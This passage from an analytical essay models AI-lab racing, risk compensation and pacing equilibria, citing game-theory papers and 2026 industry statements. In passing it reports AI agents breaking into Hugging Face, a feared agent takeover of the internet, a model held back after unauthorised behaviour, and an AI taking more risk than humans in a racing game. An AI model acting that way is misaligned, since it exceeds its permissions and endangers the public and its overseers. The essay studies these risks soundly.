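The most pessimistic models assume that coming second is about as bad as a disaster. One objection is that neither the American nor the Chinese government acts as if it believed this. If American leaders thought the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world forever, they would be unlikely to plan talks with China about testing methods. They would probably want more control over the companies building it than a voluntary accord gives them.

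The Pentagon memo partly supports the objection. It describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and devotes a lot of space to how quickly soldiers adopt new models, but it doesn't describe a point after which the loser can't recover. In a race like that, a country that falls three months behind can catch up, so it has less to lose from a three-month delay. Each side can also hold back on the condition that the other does, and stop holding back if the other cheats.

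But Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The cooperation so far has also required few sacrifices. Even bitter enemies want to avoid an accidental war, so the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, but they continued to build missiles. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries now competing over AI want to avoid a catastrophe but that their belief in its competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

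Both governments' behaviour therefore seems to fit an enmity well below 1, but it doesn't show whether they are below 0.53, the level at which two states in the game could trust each other to align. Their enmity could also change. A government that treats AI as an ordinary military technology today might decide that the winner takes all once it expects superintelligence within months. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as AI approaches human-level generality. If that happens, enmity would be highest just when skipping alignment is most dangerous, and the calm of 2026 would have been a poor predictor of how the governments would behave then.

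## When a safer technology leads competitors to take more risk

In the races described so far, competitors decide how careful to be, but the danger of skipping alignment stays fixed. If that danger fell, a careless winner would be less likely to cause a disaster, but competitors would also have less reason to be careful.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, have tended to follow the car in front more closely. People who compensate only a little still end up safer than before, but if they compensate enough, total harm rises.

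*Safety Not Guaranteed* distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm. A driver who brakes later because the brakes are better is compensating. Parking carelessly because an insurer pays for scratches is moral hazard, since the insurance doesn't make careless parking any less damaging.

### Changing one number in the two-lab game

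In the two-lab game with 55 percent odds, both labs align when the danger of skipping alignment is 20 percent. That danger could fall to 5 percent if documents about well-behaved AI, like those Tice and colleagues invented, spread across the web, because careless developers would then train their models on them too.

If its rival aligns, a lab now expects 52.25 from skipping alignment (0.55 × 0.95 × 100), up from 44, and 50 from aligning. If its rival skips, it expects 47.5 from skipping and 45 from aligning. Both labs therefore skip, which raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 5 percent and lowers each lab's expected payoff from 50 to 47.5.

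The same improvement helps if the labs were already skipping. In the version with 80 percent odds, both labs skip at a danger of 20 percent, so lowering the danger to 5 percent cuts the chance of disaster from 20 to 5 percent. The table shows the chance of disaster at other levels of danger.

| Danger of skipping | Chance of disaster if a skipper beats a payer 55% of the time | Chance of disaster if a skipper beats a payer 80% of the time |
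|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 15% | 0% | 15% |
| 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% |

In both versions, as skipping alignment becomes less dangerous, the chance of disaster stays at zero until skipping becomes worthwhile, then jumps, and then falls along with the danger. A larger alignment tax makes the jump earlier and higher.

Under Jensen and colleagues' performance-share rule, the point where labs start to skip has a simple formula. Let t be the share of performance that a lab loses by aligning and d the danger of skipping. A lab that skips against an aligned rival wins with probability 1/(2 − t), so it gains by skipping if (1 − d)/(2 − t) is more than one half. This simplifies to

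t > 2d.

A lab with an aligned rival therefore skips alignment when the tax is more than twice the danger of skipping. With the 18 percent tax that gave the 55 percent odds, it skips alignment if the danger is below about 9 percent. With the 10 percent tax that worried Leike, it skips if the danger is below 5 percent. If researchers halve the danger, they may also have to halve the tax to keep the labs aligning their systems.

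Moral hazard can produce the same choices with a worse result. Suppose the danger stays at 20 percent, but a government promises to pay a winning lab three quarters of the prize if its AI causes a disaster. Skipping against an aligned rival is then worth 0.55 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 75) = 52.25, the same as when the danger falls to 5 percent. Both labs skip in either case, but with the government's promise they cause a disaster 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

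### The same change in "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. This section extends their model to less dangerous technologies, and the results that follow are new calculations that don't appear in their paper. In the extended model, the winner causes a disaster with probability d(1 − s), where s is its safety level and d is the probability of disaster if it takes no precautions. The original model has d = 1.

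Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability. Teams weigh the benefit and cost of trimming their safety as before, but a win is now worth 1 − d(1 − s) on average instead of s, and trimming by a small amount ε adds dε to the danger instead of ε. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal:

e[1 − d(1 − s)]/μ = d/n.

Rearranging gives the risk of disaster:

d(1 − s) = 1 − dμ/(en).

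This risk rises as d falls. The formula holds until the teams have no precautions left to cut (s = 0), after which the risk equals d.

The table shows the results for two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity. The last two columns repeat the calculation for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that also know their rival's.

| d | Safety level, no information | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
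|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 60% | 72% | 53% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 67% | 67% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 13% |

When teams have no information and d falls from 1 to 0.8, leaving out a precaution becomes 20 percent less dangerous. Leaving out 25 percent more precautions would cancel that gain, but teams leave out 50 percent more, so the risk rises from 50 to 60 percent. As d falls further, the risk peaks at 67 percent and drops below the original 50 percent only once d is less than 0.5.

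With public information and full enmity, the risk falls as soon as d does. The runner-up already takes no precautions, so it can't cut any more. The leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it can maintain a safety level equal to its lead whatever the value of d. Once d is below about 0.86, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues' best-known result, that ignorance is safer, therefore depends on how dangerous a careless winner is.

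Lower enmity makes it harder for a safer technology to reduce the risk, because less hostile teams start out more careful and so have more precautions to give up. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams without information take full precautions when d is 1, so there is no risk. When d falls to 0.8, the risk rises to 20 percent, and it returns to zero only at d = 0. Even with public information, the same drop in d raises the risk from 42 to 45 percent.

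By contrast, a smaller alignment tax (a larger μ) never raises the risk in this extension. With no information, full enmity and d = 0.67, doubling μ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 67 to 33 percent. At d = 0.5, the same doubling does not change the risk, because the tax is still too large for even the first precaution to be worthwhile.

### When a breakthrough achieves nothing

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a scenario in which researchers discover how to align many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance. Every company and government learns the method, yet years later the systems they release are as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains how this could happen using a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues.

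In the model, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows how much performance it can get at each level of safety. The breakthrough raises the curve, so a company could keep its old performance and be safer, or build a more capable system at the old level of risk. If its rivals choose the more capable system, it has to follow or fall behind, and this competition can eliminate the whole gain in safety.

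The exception is a company already near the limit of the performance it can achieve, which becomes safer because it can't turn the breakthrough into a more capable system. Safety research is therefore most reliably useful when companies are reckless. If they are fairly careful, small improvements may achieve nothing, and total safety rises only once alignment reduces performance so little that companies reach the limit. Modeling Cooperation adds that safety research might also help engineers raise the limit, in which case even reckless companies would offset a little of the safety gain by taking more risk.

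This result suggests that reducing the performance lost to safety may not always make a race safer. A breakthrough can reduce both the performance developers lose by being careful and the danger of being careless. The second effect weakens their incentive to be careful, so it can cancel the first.

The group is much more doubtful that a breakthrough would increase the overall danger. In their model, this happens only if the breakthrough improves safety at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. They call these assumptions "quite restrictive" and think the result is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model also relies on narrow assumptions. It reduces the danger by the same proportion at every level of precaution and uses one specific rule for choosing the winner. It therefore shows that a safety breakthrough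 could increase the overall danger, but not how likely that is.

### How hostility changes the effect

Stafford and colleagues find another way that greater safety can increase overall risk. Making the most powerful version of a technology safer can tempt states to switch to it from a weaker version that they understand better. In the paper's plots of a race in which one state is behind, with enmity at 0.3, the overall risk jumps at two points as the most powerful version becomes safer. When that version's danger falls below about 20 percent, the states start to use it if they are level, and below about 17 percent, they use it at every stage of the race.

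The effect is easier to follow for two states that are level in the race, and the risks can be calculated from the paper's equations. In the paper's example, an attempt with the safer version wins 45 percent of the time, causes a disaster 5 percent of the time, and achieves nothing the other 50 percent. With the powerful version, only 5 percent of attempts achieve nothing.

At an enmity of 0.3, both states use the safer version as long as the powerful one causes a disaster in more than about 21 percent of attempts. The race then ends in disaster about 9 percent of the time. If safety research brings the powerful version's risk just below 21 percent, both states switch to it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster jumps to 22 percent. Researchers would have to reduce the powerful version's risk to about 8 percent to bring that chance back down to about 9 percent.

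At an enmity of 0.6, the states make this switch much earlier, at a danger of about 34 percent. If researchers then reduce the danger of the powerful version from 25 to 15 percent, the overall risk falls from 26 to 16 percent between the more hostile states, which already use it, but rises from 9 to 16 percent between the less hostile states. Improvements start to help sooner when enmity is high, but only because the states are already taking more risk.

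Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as a possible real example. Major powers have held back from fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly because they fear the weapons would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to use while substantial risks remain. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until these would greatly reduce the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. To follow this advice, researchers would need to know how much progress is enough, and a mistaken delay would withhold a real improvement from states that already use the dangerous version.

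### Partial compensation and faster safety research

If competitors can adjust their speed gradually, the extra risk they take may offset only part of a gain in safety. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tries, the labs' response offsets 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

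Even where compensation is substantial, the labs would also race faster if safety research became less productive. When it is a quarter less productive, they put as much computing power into capability research as the model permits, because they would learn too little from waiting another month to make it worthwhile. The chance of catastrophe is then 89 percent.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* distinguishes two kinds of safety improvement that have opposite effects. One reduces the danger when firms race past the safety threshold, and the other makes the threshold rise faster.

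Suppose the danger above the threshold is constant, and a year of top-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20 percent and cuts its rival's by about 10 percent. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 percent a year. If safety advances at half their top speed and both keep pace with it, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. Keeping pace therefore costs them 5 percentage points of growth, so they won't do it forever if the risk of disaster from racing is below 5 percent a year. If the risk is above 10 percent a year, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. Between 5 and 10 percent, firms may either race or keep pace with safety.

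If the danger falls from 12 to 4 percent a year, firms that would have paced themselves and run no risk race instead. After ten years above the threshold, they have a 33 percent chance of having caused a disaster. If safety research then speeds up until the threshold rises at 90 percent of top speed, firms that pace themselves give up only 1 percent of growth a year. The two boundaries fall to 1 and 2 percent, so a danger of 4 percent is again enough to make permanent racing unstable. Faster safety research acts like a smaller alignment tax, because firms give up less by being careful.

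### Seat belts and helmets

Road safety is a good place to look for real risk compensation, because millions of people have used the same safety devices for decades. In 1968 the United States issued 29 car safety standards for features such as seat belts. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers would respond to the added safety by driving more intensely, and concluded that the standards had achieved nothing overall. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention that traces the history of the idea, later work proved his results wrong.

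Drivers would have to change their behaviour a great deal to offset the benefit of seat belts completely. According to US government figures cited in *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom*, seat belts reduce the risk of death by 45 percent. To cancel that protection, belted drivers would have to get into about 82 percent more crashes that would be fatal without a belt.

The evidence on whether bicycle helmets lead cyclists to take more risk is mixed, but it doesn't show that extra risk-taking cancels out the helmets' benefit. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews earlier research in which men, but not women, cycled faster with a helmet, and other research that found no effect on speed. A 2023 review of meta-analyses, *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, reports that the estimated benefit of helmets hardly changed when researchers adjusted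 for possible risk compensation. The reviewers think the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour.

Comparing people who wear helmets with people who don't is a weak test of whether helmets lead people to take more risk, because cautious people are more likely to choose a helmet. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists* found that motorcyclists in Taiwan without helmets were more likely to be drunk or unlicensed. That difference could hide some extra risk that riders take because they are wearing helmets.

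Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They gave some people a helmet and others a baseball cap, and told both groups it was only there to hold an eye tracker. The people with helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, although a helmet couldn't protect them from anything in it. This suggests that feeling protected can make people bolder even when they are no safer. But this response differs from the calculated one in the racing models, and a laboratory task can't show how many injuries such boldness would cause on a road.

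### Does competition make AI different?

Risk compensation can happen without competition. Suppose a developer without rivals has a system worth 100, and aligning it would reduce its value to 90. If skipping alignment carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, the developer aligns the system and gets 90 rather than an expected 80. If that risk falls to 5 percent, it skips alignment and gets an expected 95. The actual chance of disaster rises from 0 to 5 percent, as it does with two labs, but the lone developer is better off by 5, while each of the two labs is worse off by 2.5. The public may lose in either case, since it bears most of the harm.

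*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing a technology until the growing danger outweighs the extra profit. The danger ends when they stop. For one set of values in the paper, the formulas imply a 78 percent chance of disaster by the latest point at which the firms would stop. If the technology becomes half as dangerous at every stage, they can go much further, and the chance of disaster rises to 83 percent. If neither firm could take market share from the other, the same change would raise the chance from 22 to 39 percent. In this example, competition greatly increases the risk, but making the technology safer adds more risk when the firms don't compete.

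A driver who speeds because of better brakes doesn't usually force anyone else to speed, but in an AI race, a company that keeps all its precautions while its rival drops some is more likely to lose. Risk compensation can therefore spread even to companies that would rather have kept the extra safety. The reward for taking a little more risk can also be much larger than on the road, where speeding saves a few minutes.

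The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had this kind of reward but hardly compensated. A winner who played like the average volunteer would have had a 50 percent chance of a setback when the maximum was 90 percent, 34 percent when it was 60, and about 6 percent when it was 10. Making the race less dangerous therefore removed most of the risk. Claude Opus 5 compensated far more in the same game, so human behaviour may be a poor guide to how much companies would compensate if they rely on AI systems for such decisions.

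How a company responds to a safer technology also depends on how finely it can adjust its precautions. If it can shorten testing by a few days, it can take slightly more risk, like a driver who goes slightly faster. But if it must train a model either with monitoring or without it, a modest fall in danger could lead it to drop monitoring altogether, causing a sudden loss of safety, as in the two-lab game.

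Even then, a fall in the danger would give the company a reason to stop monitoring its models only if it was monitoring them because it feared what they might do, rather than because the law or its customers required it.

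## Whether fear of misalignment restrains the race

A safer technology makes competitors bolder only if fear was holding them back. The biggest safety improvement of all would be a solution to alignment, and the case for expecting it to intensify the race has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fear of misalignment now holds competitors back.
2. Solving alignment would remove that fear.
3. Nothing else would restrain competitors as much.
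4. So competitors would race harder.

### What AI leaders say about slowing down

Several people who run leading AI companies say they would like to go slower. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace". He put the chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade at 50 percent. Amodei thought it might take only a year or two, and said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator suggested that he could slow down, Amodei replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out.

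In another session, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* (2026) describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

The Davos remarks are only partly about misalignment. Hassabis wanted time to "get this right societally", and much of the conversation was about jobs. Amodei's essay of 12 September is more clearly about misalignment. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the models of the day was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

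His rivals agreed within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis followed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests a less flattering motive. The American midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators had found that cracking down on AI was popular, and volunteering to slow down might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their support for pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

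Politics explains less about the July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 people signed, including many of the scientists who build the models. The signatories warn that AI progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, comments that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

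### How fast they have gone

Development sped up during the same year. Amodei himself writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) concludes that AI is speeding up AI research sooner than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that already assumed very fast progress. Jurkovic bases this on a November report about Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. By one estimate Jurkovic cites, the scenario does not reach the current speed-up until March 2027.

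Companies might have moved even faster without fear of misalignment, so fast progress doesn't prove that the fear has no effect. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a model, and Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. These are real but small cases of restraint. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day waiting period Amodei recommends to the whole industry would delay superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of a year.

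Leaders can be afraid and still go fast, because if only they slow down, much of the danger may remain. Fear can even lead a careful company to keep going, as Anthropic's argument for dropping its commitment to pause suggests. Fear also doesn't restrain leaders who don't share it. Donald Trump responded to the September appeals by saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026).

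So far, fear of misalignment seems to have made leaders willing to slow down together but only slightly willing to slow down alone. If that fear disappeared tomorrow, the immediate effect might be to remove a few weeks of delay per company.

The larger loss from solving alignment would be the chance of an international agreement to slow down. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. They think making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Jurkovic argues for aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months because, in many possible futures, the leading company won't have solved alignment in time. Both proposals would lose their main justification if someone solved alignment.

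### What a solution would leave to fear

Suppose researchers publish a method that aligns any system but reduces its performance by 18 percent. In the two-lab game, a lab that skips the method then has 55 percent odds of winning against a lab that uses it. A lab that uses the method has no reason to fear its own AI, but it still has reason to fear what would happen if it skipped the method. Against an aligned rival, aligning is worth 50 and skipping is worth 44. Aligning is better only because of the 20 percent danger of skipping, without which skipping would be worth 55.

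Once an alignment method works, fear of misalignment would still give labs a reason to take precautions, but it would no longer give them a reason to slow down. A worried lab could use the method and go as fast as it likes, whereas before it could make its system safer only by taking longer over it or not building it.

A careful lab would also fear that rivals might skip the alignment method, which gives it a reason to hurry. For example, suppose each lab would lose 50 in a disaster, whoever causes it. Winning rather than losing is then worth 100 to the careful lab if its rival aligns its AI, but 110 if the rival skips alignment, because that rival's victory would bring a 20 percent chance of disaster, an expected loss of 10.

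Leaders also act on their beliefs about alignment, which may be wrong. They could distrust a method that works and remain cautious for years, or trust one that doesn't work or that solves only the problems they know about.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, bases an argument on this last possibility. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow an AI's deployment until it is solved. One example is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may allow deployment without a solution.

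Solving a visible problem removes an obstacle to deployment, so the system arrives earlier and researchers have less time to find and solve the hidden problems. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe, but that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose visible problems would delay deployment by six years, and researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of solving a dangerous hidden problem. The hidden problem then has a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of being unsolved at deployment. If a breakthrough on the visible problems cuts the delay to three years, that chance rises to 73 percent (0.9³).

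In the comments below the post, Wei Dai says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, focuses mainly on the danger that misaligned AI will take over. If somebody solved that problem, he argues, the public and policymakers would see no remaining reason to wait, even though many problems they didn't understand would remain.

The argument depends on leaders stopping for problems they can see. One commenter calls this "the halt assumption" and doubts it. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expects competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems. In the numerical example, if the company would deploy after three years regardless,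 solving the visible problems would make the system safer without delaying deployment.

Wei Dai replies that the argument doesn't need the halt assumption if it covers only problems likely to hold up deployment. The argument then holds, but it leaves out a lot of safety research. News that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment prompted the post. A commenter thinks it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a poor "model spec", the document that sets out how its models should behave. In the commenter's view, if Carlsmith didn't work on the document, it would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

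The same commenter argues that visible problems are often the best ones to work on, because researchers can demonstrate them in real models and test possible solutions. Wei Dai's post summarises a related point from Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve visible problems in current models first to gain the knowledge they need for the hidden ones. If so, a breakthrough on visible problems shortens the time available for hidden ones but also makes each year more productive. In the example, if the yearly chance of success rose from 10 to 20 percent, the hidden problem would remain unsolved after three years 51 percent of the time, slightly less often than after the original six-year wait.

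A more general objection is that "good things are good". One commenter is suspicious when someone opposes an obvious improvement because other people will respond badly to it, and suggests working on the bad response instead. Wei Dai answers that capability researchers could use the same defence, since their work also does harm only if others deploy the result too early. The commenter sees a difference because capability research directly builds the dangerous thing. But the comparison shows that we can't decide the matter by the slogan alone and must also judge how people will respond.

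Events since the post partly support the halt assumption. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing unauthorised behaviour, so a visible problem can hold up a release. If OpenAI had solved the problem sooner, the model would have come out sooner, as Wei Dai predicts. But leaders have kept developing AI even though nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a much larger problem that many of them acknowledge. At present, solving visible problems therefore probably removes weeks or months of delay. The lost time would be much greater if governments agreed to a long slowdown until researchers had solved alignment.

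### Brakes that don't depend on fear

Physical shortages slow AI development whether or not anyone fears misalignment. Companies compete for chips, memory and energy, and must divide what they get between training new models and serving customers. "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow," Hassabis says in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Semafor adds that companies now keep private some research they might once have published, which slows the spread of ideas. It also says businesses have been slow to adopt AI where it would have real economic impact.

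If shortages like these already limit every competitor, losing the fear of misalignment can't speed up development much. A company with a fixed supply of chips can only move some of them from safety work to capability work. Suppose it spends 20 percent of its computing power on safety. Dropping half of that work would raise the computing power for everything else by an eighth, and dropping all of it by a quarter. That would still matter in a close race, and a company that used AI to improve AI might gain more from it over time.

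Another reason shortages are a poor substitute for fear is that they don't depend on how dangerous a system is. A frightened company can slow down most when a system looks most dangerous, but a shortage of memory chips slows harmless and dangerous models equally, and it ends once factories make enough chips.

Political opposition to AI could depend on how dangerous AI is. Berkowitz reports that data centres are unpopular and that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make the most advanced AI illegal. Transformer reports that even Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, suggested at Davos that AI might have to be introduced more slowly to prevent civil unrest. If AI did exactly what its developers intend, voters who worry about it wiping out humanity would have a reason to change their minds, but those who fear for their jobs would not. Solving alignment would therefore probably weaken the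 opposition without ending it.

The claim that nothing else would restrain competitors as much as fear of misalignment is therefore doubtful today, when shortages of chips and electricity seem to hold them back more. It is more plausible for the future, if fear led to an international agreement that delayed development by years, which no shortage Hassabis mentions would do.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

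*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a way to test the conclusion that competitors would race harder. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it in response to Amodei's September essay, to find out when profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (top speed). A firm's capability, A, is its total progress so far. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. While either firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems are still too capable for current safety methods.

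Until a disaster, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂).

The firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the rate β. The firm discounts future profits at the rate r.

In this example, α = 0.5, β = 0.3, r = 0.25 and g = 0.5, and the firms start level at the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If both race, their profits grow at 0.5 − 0.3 = 20 percent a year. If both pace, they advance at half that speed and their profits grow at 10 percent. A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today, so pacing forever is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.10) = 6.7 to each firm.

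Racing takes the firms above the threshold. If disasters arrive there at a constant rate h, they affect expected profits just as raising the discount rate by h would, so racing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.20 + h). When h is 20 percent a year, racing is worth 4, which is less than pacing. When h is 5 percent a year, racing is worth 10, and both firms prefer it.

Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If g rises to 0.8, firms that pace give up less growth. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.25 − 0.16) = 11.1, which is more than racing is worth even at a danger of 5 percent.

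These figures compare both firms racing with both firms pacing, but each firm controls only its own speed. At a danger of 20 percent and g = 0.5, a firm that paces while its rival races gets only 2, because its rival's systems still endanger both firms and take away its profits. If the rival is sure to race, the firm does better by racing too, which gets it 4. Racing against a rival that keeps pacing whatever happens is worth 10, more than the 6.7 from pacing together. Both firms keep pacing because each expects the other to react. If a firm speeds up and its rival immediately does the same, it gets 4 instead of 6.7.

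General formulas give the two boundaries for the danger, which were 5 and 10 percent a year in the earlier example. Permanent pacing can be an equilibrium only if the danger is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that each firm gives up by pacing. Racing at all times is an equilibrium only if the danger is no more than (1 − g)α. With the present numbers, the boundaries are 10 and 25 percent a year at g = 0.5, and 4 and 10 percent at g = 0.8.

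| Danger per year | Speed of safety research (g) | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 6.7 | 2.9 | Pacing |
| 20% | 0.5 | 6.7 | 4 | Pacing or racing |
| 5% | 0.5 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing |
| 20% | 0.8 | 11.1 | 4 | Pacing |
| 5% | 0.8 | 11.1 | 10 | Pacing or racing |

The last column covers equilibria in which firms respond only to their current positions. In the third row, threats based on past behaviour couldn't sustain permanent pacing either, since a firm can get at least 10 by racing, whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's proof of the stronger result, that both firms must race at top speed forever, doesn't apply here because it requires the discount rate plus the danger to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β). That limit is 1.7 here, and the sum is 0.3.

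Where both patterns are possible, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, so the September statements could matter even if they were easy to make. If every firm believes the others will pace, pacing may become the best choice for each. But a statement can't help in the third row of the table, where the danger is too low for permanent pacing to last.

Restraint also depends on how far ahead of safety research the firms already are. Suppose they are level with each other but above the threshold. At a danger of 20 percent and g = 0.5, the model's formulas imply that they would pause for up to about two years to let safety research catch up. If safety research needed longer, they would keep racing, because during a pause their existing systems would remain dangerous and their profits would not grow. At a danger of 12 percent, they would pause for at most about seven months.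 A safer technology can therefore weaken restraint well before it makes pacing impossible.

Cooperation between firms can also be dangerous. At a danger of 20 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's results imply an equilibrium in which two firms take turns developing risky systems, and both prefer this to pacing. A firm's profits grow by 50 percent a year during its own turn, while discounting and danger together reduce their value by only 45 percent. Each firm accepts the danger during its rival's turn because it will get its own turn. An agreement between companies could therefore leave the public exposed to a risk that suits the companies.

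Faster safety research may not prevent racing either. If the danger is constant above the threshold, both boundaries approach zero as g approaches 1, so almost any danger is enough to rule out racing. But if the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, because firms that race would stay close to the threshold for a long time and run little risk.

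In this model, a partial solution to alignment can therefore favour racing if it lowers h, or pacing if it raises g. A complete solution, which worked for every future system, would raise the threshold so high that the firms could never reach it. They would then race at top speed, with no danger from misalignment.

All of this assumes that firms respond to the level of danger. The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment hardly did. If real companies respond as little, solving alignment would change their speed less than the model implies.

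### Would a faster race be a bad thing?

A harder race isn't necessarily worse. At a danger of 5 percent, each firm gets 10 from racing and 6.7 from pacing, after allowing for the chance of a disaster. At a danger of zero, each gets 20 from racing. If misalignment were the only harm and everybody used a method that prevented it, slowing down would only postpone the benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Many families would suffer similar losses from a delay that protected nobody.

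For a danger that is low but not zero, the firms' preferences are a poor guide to what everyone should want. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took the losses of society into account. In the example with a danger of 5 percent, racing makes the two firms better off by 6.7 in total. If a disaster also costs the rest of the world an amount L, racing brings an expected loss of L/6, discounted at the same rate as the profits. The public's loss is greater than the firms' gain once L exceeds 40 times one firm's initial yearly profit. For firms that each earn $10 billion a year, that is $400 billion, and Amodei thinks that AI agents taking over the internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. (The calculation leaves out what the public gains from faster progress, which would raise the limit.)

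An alignment method that reduces performance would also leave some danger, because a competitor might skip it. The case for welcoming a faster race is therefore strongest if the method reduces performance so little that nobody has a reason to skip it. Even then, the method would prevent only the harm from misalignment, and Amodei's reasons for slowing down also include bioterrorism, cyberattacks and economic disruption.

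## What a race would still be about if alignment were solved

If researchers found an alignment method that worked on every system and everybody trusted it, the race would still have a winner and losers. How hard they competed would depend on how much better winning was than losing, and solving alignment would change the value of both.

### Two changes in the stakes

Solving alignment makes winning worth more. If a system would be worth V but has probability p of ending in disaster, its expected value is (1 − p)V. Solving alignment raises that to V.

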